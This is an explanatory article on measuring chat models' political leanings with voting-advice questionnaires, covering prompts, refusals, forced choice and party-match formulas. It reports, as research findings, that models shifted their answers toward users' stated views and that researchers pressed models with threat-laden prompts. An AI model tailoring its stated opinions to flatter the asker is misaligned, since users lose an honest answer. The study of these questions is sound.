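# Political Opinion Questionnaires as a Measure of Chat Models: Answers, Scoring and Validity

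## Voting-advice questionnaires and what it means to give one to a chat model

A voting advice application (VAA) is a website that compares a citizen's answers to a list of policy statements with those of parties or candidates. The sites open in the weeks before an election. Voters agree or disagree with each statement, then see the parties ranked by percentage match. Since about 2023, researchers have also put these statements to chat models such as ChatGPT, calculated the same percentages, and reported which parties each model resembles. Most report a resemblance to left-wing parties. How far that result can be trusted depends on several steps between the statement and the percentage, most of which a voter using the site never has to think about.

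### The questionnaires and the people who use them

*Voting Advice Applications* (Ladner and Pianzola, 2015) describes what all these sites share. The questionnaire usually has between 30 and about 75 items, each with up to five possible answers. Parties or candidates fill in the same questionnaire, or experts place the parties on each item using manifestos and media reports. A program then computes the overlap between the voter and each party, using a formula that varies by site, and lists the best match first. This follows proximity voting, a theory from the 1950s in which voters choose the party or candidate whose positions are closest to their own.

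Several studies of chat models use Wahl-O-Mat, a German site that the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) has run since 2002. Its recent editions have 38 statements, which users answer with agree, neutral or disagree. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for the federal election of February 2025. Voters answer the statements, may give double weight to those that matter more to them, choose which parties to compare, and receive a ranking. One statement that year concerned continued military support for Ukraine, and another a minimum wage of 15 euros by 2026. A team of political scientists, educators, statisticians and young voters drafts the statements, and the parties send back their answers with a short justification for each. In *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht 1 Million Nutzungen*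 (2026), a press release for a state election, the agency calls the tool a first orientation and says it is not a voting recommendation.

The Dutch StemWijzer is older. It began in 1989 as a booklet of 60 quotations from election programmes, with a scoring table for working out the closest party by hand, according to *About the StemWijzer* by ProDemos, the civic education body that makes it. Today it has 30 statements, which voters answer with "agree", "disagree" or "no opinion". "No opinion" differs slightly from the German "neutral", which a voter can also choose as a considered middle position. The October 2025 edition included questions on whether the Netherlands should abolish the tax deduction for mortgage interest and whether illegal residence should become a crime (ProDemos, *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd*, 2025).

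Smartvote, in Switzerland, matches voters with individual candidates as well as party lists. For the 2023 parliamentary election it offered 75 questions, or 30 in a quick version, according to smartvote's page *National Council elections 2023*. Most questions have four answers, from a plain no to a plain yes, without a midpoint. But smartvote (2026) also lists a longer agreement scale and, for budget questions, a five-step scale from spending much less to spending much more. EU and I, a site for elections to the European Parliament, gives voters across the member states the same questionnaire, with five options including a neutral midpoint. So a person or chat model with a mild preference must choose a side on most Swiss questions, can choose the middle option on the German site, and can give a mild answer on the European one.

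Voting-advice questionnaires are widely used. The bpb (2026) counts more than 160 million uses of Wahl-O-Mat since 2002, 26 million of them before the 2025 federal election. Voters completed StemWijzer more than 8 million times before the 2025 Dutch election, according to ProDemos' annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). smartvote issued 2.1 million recommendations for the 2023 elections, with about 4,900 candidates taking part, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. These figures count completed questionnaires, and many people fill in more than one. For this reason, Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2026), in *How Many People Use Voting Advice Applications*, used post-election surveys, which ask a sample of citizens whether they used such a site. In 2023 the share was 20% in Switzerland and 68% in Finland, where turnout was 72.6%. For EU and I, they report only that it has millions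 of users at each European election. Garzia, Marschall and colleagues (2026), in *Voting Advice Applications*, an editorial in the journal *Politics and Governance*, cite a September 2025 census that found at least one voting advice application in each of more than 80 countries.

### Why researchers took these statements and not others

Researchers had two other sources of political statements available. One is the Political Compass Test (PCT), a popular online quiz with 62 statements and no neutral option. It places the respondent on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (authoritarian to libertarian). The quiz doesn't need answers from political parties. Its makers decide which direction each answer moves the respondent, and anyone who uses the result adopts those decisions.

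Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object to using the quiz as a research instrument. There is little documentation of how its makers developed the statements or whom they tested them on. Some statements push respondents towards an answer, and others, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things," have no obvious bearing on politics.

Opinion polls are the other source, and Faulborn and colleagues prefer them. They take items from the World Values Survey, an international study that researchers have used for decades to measure social and political attitudes. One item concerns the merits of a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections. Such polls have a documented design and answers from large samples of people, so a researcher can compare a model with a population. But they don't include parties' answers, so someone must decide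 which answer to each item is left-wing before a researcher can say that a model leans left. In this study, two of the authors did so by hand for 89 statements from the survey and the PCT. Their Cohen's kappa on whether agreeing with a statement was left-wing or right-wing was 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two raters and 0 means the agreement expected from chance. That is respectable, but they still disagreed on some statements.

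A VAA removes this step. If the Greens answered "agree" to a statement and the model does too, that counts as one match with the Greens. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) say a main reason they used VAAs is that the comparison does not depend on a questionnaire designer's view of what counts as left or right. They add that the statements cover many areas of practical policy, from environmental protection to government spending, whereas a two-axis quiz reduces all the answers to a single point. Their collection has 239 statements from the VAAs of seven European countries, with the parties' answers.

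Some labelling is still needed, because a researcher must call the Greens a party of the left to get from "resembles the Greens" to "resembles the left". But this means judging a handful of parties whose general position few people dispute, rather than dozens of single sentences. Ceron and colleagues went back to labelling statements by hand when they wanted to know in which areas a model leaned one way or the other. Three annotators sorted the statements under eight policy positions borrowed from Smartvote. They agreed well on restrictive migration policy (a kappa of 0.88, using a version for three raters) and much less well on law and order (0.58).

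### One trial, from prompt to code

The Wahl-O-Mat for the 2024 European election contained 38 statements, including "The EU should be allowed to levy its own taxes." In *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024) gave all 38 to five open chat models from the Llama and Mistral families. The models were instruction-tuned, meaning that after learning to predict text, they were trained further to follow instructions and converse. They are now outdated, but the steps for testing a current model are the same.

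A trial often starts with a system prompt, an instruction that comes before anything the user writes and sets the model's role. The English version of the one Rettenberger and colleagues used was "You are an honest bot who evaluates political statements with your opinion." The user's message then contained the statement, the question whether the model agreed, the three permitted answers ("Yes", "Neutral", "No") and an instruction never to explain. This kind of message is called a forced-choice prompt. Software marks for the model where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, and the researchers placed the words "My opinion in one word:" after that mark. The model therefore had to continue a sentence it appeared to have started itself. They did this to get a single word and prevent evasive replies.

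Researchers also choose how to word the answer options. The German site uses "agree" and "disagree", which Rettenberger and colleagues shortened to yes and no. Dormuth and colleagues asked whether the model had a "neutral, favorable or unfavorable view" of each statement. Ceron and colleagues allowed only two answers, for or against, and varied their wording.

Unlike a person filling in the questionnaire, a chat model produces its reply by random sampling. At each point in the reply, the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one of them at random. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to be drawn, and the sampling temperature, *T*, sets how much more likely. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*).

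Suppose that a model can answer only "Yes" or "No", and that "Yes" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "Yes" 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model always answers "Yes". The model is the same in each case, yet it looks like a firm supporter of European taxes at the lowest setting and opposes them in more than a quarter of its replies at a temperature of 1.

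One reply cannot show which of these cases applies, so most studies ask repeatedly. Rettenberger and colleagues, however, went through the questionnaire only once in each language, and their description of the method gives no temperature. Dormuth and colleagues, who point to the single round as a weakness, ran every prompt five times on three models of early 2025. Ceron and colleagues drew 30 replies to each prompt and tested whether the more frequent answer's lead was larger than chance would produce. The 73% model above would give five identical replies about one time in five, which might pass for a settled position, but it would almost never give 30 identical replies.

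The last step is coding, in which the researcher assigns each reply to one of the permitted answers. This is trivial for a one-word reply, but a person or a second program has to interpret a paragraph. Faulborn and colleagues let their models write freely in response to nearly all of their prompts and trained a classifier to sort the replies into agree, disagree, neutral and unrelated. They kept only the replies that the classifier sorted with high confidence and discarded about a third of the data. Any study also needs a rule for non-answers, in which the model refuses, hedges or argues both sides instead of picking an option. Once every statement has a code, the researcher enters the codes into the VAA as a voter would, or applies its formula, to get a party agreement score, which is a percentage for each party that expresses how close the model's answers are to that party's.

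### Reliability and validity

Two concepts from psychological testing, reliability and validity, help in judging such a score. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is said to measure.

A researcher can repeat a question to a chat model by sending the same prompt again, so that any difference in the answer comes from random sampling. The researcher can also send an equivalent prompt, with the statement reworded or the options reordered, to see whether the answer stays the same. Ceron and colleagues require both. They reason that a model whose answer changes with the phrasing is reacting to the phrasing, so its reply is not evidence of a political position.

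A reliable score can still be invalid. Suppose a model agrees with every statement, a tendency that survey researchers call acquiescence. If it is given the same 38 statements a hundred times, it will produce the same party percentages every time. The top party will be whichever one answered "agree" most often, so the score will have measured the model's tendency to agree. But if the percentages change from one run to the next for no political reason, no single run can be a valid measure of a lasting position.

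Faulborn and colleagues also point out that people rarely order a chat model to reply with one word, so results from a test that does may not hold for ordinary conversations. Psychologists call this a lack of ecological validity.

These problems matter less when the respondent is a citizen. Voters know what they think and can check a Wahl-O-Mat percentage against it. If the result surprises them, they can change an answer, reweight a statement, or read why a party took its position, and they can still vote for a different party. When a chat model takes the questionnaire, readers often see only the percentage, and there is no voting decision for which a rough orientation would be enough.

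### Stance, bias and worldview

A stance is the position, for or against, that one reply takes on one statement. A model that replies "Yes" to the sentence about European taxes has expressed a stance. Reports on chat models often infer a political character directly from a few dozen stances. Ceron and colleagues set two conditions for drawing that conclusion.

They count a stance as a political bias only if it is reliable. The model must take the same side of a policy however the researcher words the statement or the instructions, and it must reverse its answer when the statement is reversed. A model that supports the 15-euro minimum wage in all these cases has a bias in this sense, even if it has no steady position on anything else. The word "bias" here implies no criticism beyond the fact that the model favours one view where the public holds several.

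For Ceron and colleagues, a political worldview also requires consistency across policies, which can take either of two forms. A model may take consistent positions within a broad policy issue, for example by backing the minimum wage and most other measures that expand the welfare state. Or it may stay on the left, or on the right, from one issue to the next. The difference matters when describing a model as "left". A model could reliably favour both strict environmental rules and tougher policing, which is roughly the mixture they found in the larger models of the time. It would then be consistent within each issue but have no consistent place on the left-right scale. An average over all statements might still put it nearest to a party of the left, because the questionnaire had more items on the environment than on policing.

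Faulborn and colleagues define political bias as a position on the spectrum from left to right. Drawing on political scientists' definition of an ideology as a set of stable, connected ideas, they conclude that a model which argues for both sides has no political bias to measure. So a model with one firm view on one policy and no pattern elsewhere is biased by the definition of Ceron and colleagues, but would show little or no bias on the measure of Faulborn and colleagues. When two studies disagree on whether a model is biased, they may be using different definitions.

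### From "the model agreed" to "the model leans left"

Readers who learn that a chat model matched the Greens far more closely than the parties of the right usually conclude that the model leans left, and expect the lean to show when the model is used for other things. This inference depends on each of the following premises.

1. **The reply is a real answer.** When the model writes "Yes", the word expresses support for the statement. It is not merely what was left over after the prompt had forbidden every other kind of reply.

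2. **The scoring is neutral.** The rules that turn answers into percentages, including the treatment of neutral answers and non-answers, do not themselves lift some parties above others.

3. **The answer is stable.** The model would take the same side if the researcher sampled another reply, reworded the statement or listed the options in a different order.

4. **The answer does not depend on the asker.** The model is not fitting its reply to the views it attributes to the person who put the question, a tendency known as sycophancy. A conservative user and a socialist user would receive the same answer.

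5. **The statements sample politics fairly.** The 30 or 38 or 75 items stand in for political disagreement in general, so that a model close to the left on these would also be close to it on a different and equally reasonable selection.

6. **The score carries over to other conduct.** A model that sides with the left on a questionnaire also does so when it summarises a news story, drafts a speech or advises a voter.

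Narrower claims need fewer premises. We can establish by counting alone, without any of the six premises, that a model's coded replies to 38 statements, under one prompt on one day, matched the Greens' answers more often than those of the far-right AfD. The claim that the model *favours* the Greens' positions on those statements needs the premises about real answers, stability and the asker. The claim that it leans left in politics generally also needs neutral scoring and a fair sample of statements. The warning that chatbots will tilt what millions of people read needs all six premises, and it has the most practical importance of the claims made from such tests.

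## What counts as an answer when a model refuses, hedges or is forced to choose

A chat model asked whether Germany should have a minimum wage of 15 euros may reply with paragraphs on low pay and lost jobs and a reminder that it has no political opinions. Wahl-O-Mat has no answer option for such a reply. The researcher can record it as "neutral", skip the statement, or make the prompt stricter until the model picks an option. Each choice can lead to a different party agreement score, and a stricter prompt also makes the model write something it would not otherwise have written.

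### Neutral answers, two-sided replies and refusals

An answer is valid if it is one of the questionnaire's options, so the same reply can be valid on one questionnaire and invalid on another. For example, "neutral" is valid on Wahl-O-Mat but not on the PCT, which has four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and none for an undecided respondent.

A neutral answer takes a middle position that someone could dispute, for example that the arguments for and against the 15-euro wage are about equally strong. A two-sided reply sets out the same arguments without weighing them. In a refusal, the model declines to take a position, usually on the grounds that it is an AI or that the matter is political.

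A neutral answer and a two-sided reply can be worded very similarly. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, distinguishes them by whether the model presents the balance as its own view. "I think both sides have real merit" counts as a position, while a description of both sides that endorses neither counts as a refusal. This matters for a party score because a party that answered "neutral" on the minimum wage agrees with a model that finds the two cases equally strong, but shares no position with a model that declined to judge.

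Coders often merge refusals with neutral answers. Many record a refusal as "neutral", but Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*. They collected free-text replies to 105 statements on American politics and had a second model sort them into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer". They deliberately left out a middle category, so a reply that endorsed a middle position had to be counted as a refusal. By this count, GPT-3.5 avoided answering 92.55% of the time and a small Llama model 55.02%. The researchers conclude that such models are much less ideological than earlier studies had claimed. That fairly describes what users of those models would have read, but the 92.55% combines refusals with any moderate opinions GPT-3.5 expressed.

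### What people mean by the middle option

Survey researchers have long known that people choose the middle of a scale for several reasons. *Middle alternatives revisited* reports a 2008 British experiment in which interviewers asked more than 3,000 adults about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food, then asked everyone who had chosen "neither/nor" why. Only 16%, 13% and 25% of them, respectively, said they held an opinion in the middle, while most had no opinion.

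People who chose the middle option to hide a "don't know" reported more interest in politics or science than those who admitted it, presumably because they felt they ought to have a view. Printing "don't know" on the answer card did not change how many people chose the middle. The researchers deliberately picked obscure topics, so the share of hidden "don't knows" would probably be smaller for a familiar topic like the minimum wage.

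Users of voting advice applications do much the same. *'Neither Agree, Nor Disagree'* (2012) analyses the reasons 71 users of the Greek site *Helpmevote* gave for choosing the midpoint of its five-point scale. Some didn't know enough, some were torn, and some rejected an assumption in the statement. Van Outersterp, Kamoen and Holleman (2016), in *Inwisselbaar of niet?*, studied the format StemWijzer used at the time, which had a middle option and a separate way to skip the question. StemWijzer counted a middle answer towards the voting advice and ignored a skipped one. The 55 participants used the two interchangeably and were unaware that the choice affected their advice.

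A chat model's "neutral" is at least as hard to interpret. Rettenberger and colleagues allowed only "Yes", "Neutral" and "No" and forbade any explanation, so a model trained to stay out of politics could come close to declining only by answering "Neutral". A model that had weighed the arguments and found them equal could have given the same answer. The British interviewers' remedy, a follow-up question, takes almost no effort with a chat model. But the explanation would be another generated reply, and it might not describe what produced the first.

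Wachter and colleagues dropped the middle category, citing research that found a middle option improves the validity of questions on which many people really are neutral and harms it on polarising ones. Voting-advice questionnaires include most of their statements because parties disagree about them, so this finding is an argument against the "neutral" option they offer. The British researchers would keep a midpoint, because some people do hold middle positions, but would give it a clearer label than "neither/nor".

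### The forced-choice experiments of 2024

The best-known evidence on refusals and forced choice comes from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024). The paper first reviews 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass Test to a language model. Ten of them used a prompt meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

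Röttger and colleagues gave 10 chat models from 2023 all 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, with the four options listed but no instruction to choose one, and set the temperature to zero. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth, a version of GPT-3.5, gave one. The Llama 2 models gave valid answers to at most 45.2% of the statements. A small Mistral model gave the most, at 75.8%. So the published reports of ChatGPT's position on the political compass mostly described a model that would have answered hardly any of the questions if it had not been forced to choose.

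Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, typically because it was an AI. But 63 went on to argue both sides, and 22 argued for only one, which is close to taking a stance. Only 6 were outright refusals. Replies with a disclaimer were therefore often still informative. Even people found the replies hard to classify. The two readers disagreed on 18 of the 100, and in 10 of those only one of them saw a refusal.

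The researchers then tried four increasingly forceful instructions. The first told the model to answer only with the label of an option. The second added that it had to pick one of the four. The third added "or I will lose my job", and the fourth also said that the user's grandmother would die. Including the unforced prompt, there were five levels of forcing.

Compliance varied by model. One Mistral model gave 100% valid answers under all four forced prompts, and both versions of GPT-3.5 gave at least 80.6%, but both versions of GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers whatever the threat. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped once the prompt mentioned a lost job. A researcher comparing these models on one prompt would therefore have had a full set of answers for some and almost none for others.

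In their next experiment, Röttger and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice format and tested the two models that had complied best, GPT-3.5 and the small Mistral model. They asked for the kind of text people request from chat models, such as a blog post or an opinion piece giving the writer's view of the statement. They used 10 versions of the request and still told the model to take a clear stance. GPT-4 sorted the results into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", with "neither" covering both refusals and two-sided replies.

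GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in most of the multiple-choice versions but disagreed with them in most of the open-ended ones. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. On the economic axis, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral's moved the model to the right. On the social axis, 84.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 69.2% of Mistral's went from authoritarian to libertarian.

Every statement on which the models' answer changed went from agreement in the multiple-choice format to disagreement in the essays. A political shift should produce changes both ways, since agreeing with some PCT statements is left-wing and agreeing with others is right-wing. The more right-wing results in the essays therefore look more like the effect of acquiescence in the multiple-choice format, a habit of disagreeing in essays, or both. In a sample of 200 essays that the researchers checked by hand,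 79% disagreed with the statement. The experiment shows that the format can reverse the answer on roughly a third of the statements. It doesn't establish which format better represents the model's opinion, and rewording the request changed the answers in both.

### How often the models of 2026 decline

These models are now outdated, and GPT-5.5 in particular behaves quite differently from its predecessors. Three 2026 studies report refusal rates for overlapping sets of models. Timoneda ran scripted conversations in which a user asked whether abortion should be legal and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Wightman, Bied and De Bie, in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, asking for a number on a scale. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* measures how often models decline to help when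 a user asks for one side of a political argument.

| Developer | Abortion, pressed twice (Timoneda) | European Social Survey (Wightman and colleagues) | Arguing one side (*Reducing Political Manipulation*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7% (GPT-5.5) | 4.6% (GPT-5.5) | 1% (GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic | 92% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 20.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 3% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| DeepSeek | 76% (V4 Flash) | 1.2% (V4) | 7% (V4 Pro) |
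| xAI | 85% (Grok 4.3) | not tested | 10% (Grok 4.3) |
| Google | 100% (Gemma 4) | not tested | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Only GPT-5.5 answers readily throughout. How often the other models answer depends mostly on what the researcher asked. Anthropic's models declined to give a view on abortion in nine out of ten replies, but they almost always wrote a one-sided argument when asked to, a task where the opinion is the user's.

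The survey column is low for several reasons. Many of the 47 questions concern personal values and are less divisive than abortion. Asking for a whole number is also a mild form of forcing, close to the gentlest of Röttger and colleagues' instructions. Timoneda also counts two-sided replies as refusals. The third study shows how much this can matter, because it counts refusals separately from replies in which the model volunteers opposing arguments. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3% of the time and added opposing arguments 42% of the time, compared with 1% and 37% for GPT-5.5. Counting every such caveat as a refusal would make both models' refusal rates much higher.

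The share of truly neutral answers is harder to estimate, because most studies either have no category for them or include other replies in it. Timoneda codes them separately. When the user had revealed nothing about themselves, GPT-5.5 refused the abortion question in only 2% of replies, and its first answers averaged 6.79 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). That is a mildly pro-choice position, outside the 4 to 6 range that Timoneda had defined in advance as neutral. Grok 4.3 refused in 98% of replies, and the rare first answers in which it took a position averaged exactly 5. The other four models refused every time. If a coder scored refusals at 5, Grok 4.3 and these four models would all look moderate, even though the four had stated no position.

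Leaving out non-answers avoids that mistake but can bias which models or questions remain. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared models' forecasts from the 2024 election season with polls, and had to exclude models that refused to make any. They note that the remaining models may not be a random selection, since they more readily produce a confident number. One model, Claude 3 Haiku, declined to predict how voters would rate Kamala Harris but did so for Donald Trump. Exclusions can also skew the set of questions. Wightman and colleagues dropped 8 questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions. Similarly, a party agreement score that skips non-answers is based on the statements a model answers most readily, which may be the ones on which parties differ least.

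### Getting a stance out of a reply

Researchers turn a reply into a stance in four main ways, and the choice of method affects both the stance recorded and how many refusals remain in the data.

The simplest way to score a reply is to search it for the label of an option. This works when the model writes "3) Agree" and fails when it discusses several options before settling on one, or on none. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried simple text matching on chat models' replies to questions from American opinion polls, and it assigned only 55% of them correctly. Careful rules do better. Wightman and colleagues checked theirs by hand on 127 replies that were more than a bare number and found 97.6% correct. Most of those replies were refusals or otherwise invalid, so the rules handled non-answers well.

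In a second method, the researcher ignores the written reply and compares the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B" and "C" as the first token. The letter with the highest probability counts as the answer. This is quick, and it gives degrees of preference, not just a single choice. But it assumes that the model would have started its reply with a letter, and chat models often start with "Sure" or an apology.

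Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's most probable option letter differs from the answer in its written text. They put 414 poll questions to six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, shuffling the options ten times. With the least restrictive instruction, the mismatch rate was 66.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, because a model can give "C" the highest probability among the letters and then write that it would rather not answer, but a good deal remained when refusals were set aside.

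Telling the model to start with a letter reduced the mismatch in most models. Showing it an example of the format introduced a new error. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up on multiple-choice questions, concludes that written answers also change less than first-token choices when researchers vary the prompt. First-token scoring is even harder to use with current models, because many reason at length before they answer and some providers disclose the probabilities of only the top few tokens.

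In the third method, the model writes freely and a second model classifies the reply. Wang and colleagues trained such a classifier on about 1,000 labelled replies and reached 99% accuracy. Röttger and colleagues' GPT-4 classifier was as accurate on essays in which the model had been told to take a clear stance. Hedged replies are harder to classify. Timoneda had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge every answer, and they agreed on 93.9% of them. Agreement with a human coder on 700 answers was lower, with a weighted kappa of 0.71. The two judges were also among the models being tested, which could have skewed the results, but the main findings held when Timoneda recalculated them with each judge alone.

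The fourth is to restrict the output. The software blocks every token that would not lead to a listed option, so the model cannot give an invalid reply. It also cannot refuse unless the researcher has included a refusal among the options.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight variants of these methods on 32 million simulated survey responses from ten open models. They described a real survey respondent to the model, had it predict that person's answer, and compared the prediction with the real answer. They also presented the options as words or letters, in the original or reversed order, and measured whether the model's answer stayed the same. The table gives four of the eight variants. Accuracy is an F1 score from 0 to 1, and the agreement figures are kappas for models with 32 to 70 billion parameters.

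| Method | Gain in accuracy on the 2025 German vote | Agreement when the options change form |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | baseline | 0.27 |
| Token probabilities after the words "My answer is" | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| Restricted output | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Free text, then classification | 0.18 | 0.76 |

Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities. They recommend restricted output as the first choice because it predicted people's answers best overall and needs far less computation than free text. Having the model reason before answering did not consistently help.

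Their recommendation is for simulating people, and they leave open whether it extends to measuring models. It probably does not extend fully. A German voter voted for some party, so a method that always returns a party has a correct answer to find. A model asked for its own view of the minimum wage may have none, and restricted output will return one anyway. The stability results carry over better, because an answer that depends on whether an option is called "A" or "agree" is useless for either purpose. Classified free text is as stable as restricted output, and only free text shows refusals and two-sided replies. It therefore looks like the better choice for studying political leaning, provided that the classifier has separate categories for those responses.

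### Does forcing reveal a preference or create one?

Defenders of forced-choice prompts think that models refuse because training has taught them to avoid politics, and that a firm prompt reveals the political leaning a refusal hides. Röttger and colleagues quote an earlier study's claim that such a prompt lets the model "manifest its inherent biases".

Research on people gives some support to leaving out a "no opinion" option. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments in household surveys. Respondents who made little effort were more likely to choose "no opinion", and more people chose it late in the questionnaire. Removing the option did not lower the quality of the answers. The paper concluded that offering it may hide some real opinions.

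Timoneda has evidence that models, too, can answer when they like. As a control, the scripted users asked about pineapple on pizza. Claude Opus 4.8, which had refused 92% of the time on abortion, refused 1% of the time on pizza, and Gemma 4 went from 100% to 27%. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy and not a missing capacity. (The case is weaker for the Mistral model, which declined to commit itself on pizza in 58% of replies.)

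A model can state a preference without having a settled one. When asked about pizza, every system shifted its answer towards what the user had said they liked. If the systems did give an opinion on abortion, it might also shift towards the user's view, leaving no fixed position for the questionnaire to measure.

Röttger and colleagues object to forcing a choice at all, arguing that if a model takes sides only when compelled, the side it takes is poor evidence about the model. The mechanics of a forced choice support them. A model computes some probability for "Yes" and some for "No" after any text, even a statement made of nonsense words. Once the prompt or the software rules out every other answer, the model gives whichever of the two is more probable, however small the difference. We therefore learn nothing from the mere fact that it gave an answer. Survey methodologists use the term "forced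 directional" responding for the human version, in which a neutral person picks a side because there is no neutral option.

Wachter and colleagues easily removed GPT-3.5's restraint through further training. Its rate of avoidance fell from 92.55% to 0.42% after training on liberal texts, and to 1.66% after training on conservative texts. But the training also supplied new opinions, so we can't use the resulting answers to infer what opinions the model had before, or whether it had any.

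The dispute is partly empirical, and Krosnick and colleagues' method suggests how to make progress on it. They tested whether the extra answers were real by checking whether they were consistent over time and changed sensibly when the question changed. For a chat model, the equivalent test is Ceron and colleagues' requirement that a stance stay the same when the statement is reworded and flip when it is reversed. A forced answer that passes reflects a disposition of some kind, even if users seldom see it, while one that fails was created by the prompt. I expect both kinds in the same questionnaire, which is a reason to test each statement rather than accept or reject all forced answers.

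A practical reply to Röttger and colleagues is that users also force models to choose. People who want to know how to vote don't always accept two balanced paragraphs. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) note that OpenAI said in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even on request. Yet the models they tested usually named a party when pressed directly. Atkinson and Saproza then had Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party to each of 6,022 German survey respondents. If people press models this way in ordinary use, answers given under pressure are part of the models' real-world behavior.

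This justifies pressing a model in a test, but it does not justify every method. Atkinson and Saproza's model matched a party to the voter's own priorities, which is advice rather than a stance of the model's own. A user who presses a model also leaves it free to refuse again, whereas restricted output or a demand for a one-word answer does not. Gemma 4's first replies on abortion were long and two-sided, and under pressure it wrote that the question had no objective answer. It never took a side in 900 replies. A forced-choice score for Gemma on that question would report an opinion that the model did not express even after two rounds of ordinary insistence.

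## How answers are turned into a score

Once a researcher has coded every reply, a formula turns the codes into a percentage match with each party or a point on a political map. Voting-advice sites use different formulas, so the same answers can give different percentages, or even a different top party.

Suppose a questionnaire has five statements that propose a 15-euro minimum wage, a wealth tax, a motorway speed limit, longer prison sentences and continued military aid to Ukraine. "Agree" counts as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "disagree" as −1.

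| | Minimum wage | Wealth tax | Speed limit | Longer sentences | Aid to Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Party L | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Party C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Party R | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

### Comparing answers one statement at a time

The simplest rule, exact match, is the share of statements on which the model and the party gave the same answer. The model matches party L on four of the five statements, party C only on the speed limit and party R only on Ukraine, so it scores 80% with L and 20% with each of the others. StemWijzer uses this rule. Exact match gives no partial credit, so if a party answers "agree", a neutral answer from the model scores the same as "disagree".

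City-block distance gives partial credit. It adds up the gaps between the two sets of answers, as a walker in a city with a street grid adds up blocks. If *x*ᵢ is the model's answer to statement *i*, *y*ᵢ the party's answer and *n* the number of statements, then

agreement = 100 × (1 − Σ|*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ| / 2*n*).

The largest possible gap on one statement is 2. The model's gaps add up to 1 out of a possible 10 with party L, 4 with party C and 7 with party R, which gives scores of 90%, 60% and 30%.

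Wahl-O-Mat uses this rule, expressed in points, as the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (bpb) explains in its one-page *Rechenmodell* (2022). A party gets 2 points if it gives the same answer as the user, 1 if only one of them is neutral, and 0 if their answers are opposite. Points count double for statements the user marks as important. Skipped statements earn no points and don't count toward the maximum. In the bpb's example, the user skips two of the 38 statements and marks seven of the rest as important, so the maximum is 36 × 2 + 7 × 2 = 86 points. The best-placed party gets 54 of them, or 62.8%. A chat model's coded replies come without weights, so a researcher has to treat all statements as equally important or ask the model which ones matter most.

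A third rule squares each gap before adding:

agreement = 100 × (1 − Σ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² / 4*n*).

When the differences are squared, an opposite answer adds four times as much to the total as a neighbouring one, compared with twice as much under city-block distance. The model scores 95% with party L, 80% with party C and 35% with party R. Some sites use Euclidean, or straight-line, distance, taking the square root of both the summed squares and the maximum before dividing. This keeps the parties in the same order but lowers the percentages to 78%, 55% and 19%.

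Smartvote used the Euclidean formula until 2025 and now uses city-block distance, according to its *Voting recommendation* page for candidates. Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) illustrates the new rule with a voter who answers "yes" to four questions and a candidate who answers "no", "rather no", "rather yes" and "yes". With the candidate's answers coded as 0, 25, 75 and 100, the two have 50% agreement. The old formula would have given 36%. A model's smartvote percentages from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, even if its answers were identical.

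Squaring can also change which party comes first. Suppose a model takes a firm side on all five statements, and a party agrees with it on three and opposes it on two. City-block distance gives that party 60% and party C, which is neutral on every statement, 50%. With squared distance, the first party still has 60%, but party C rises to 75% and comes first.

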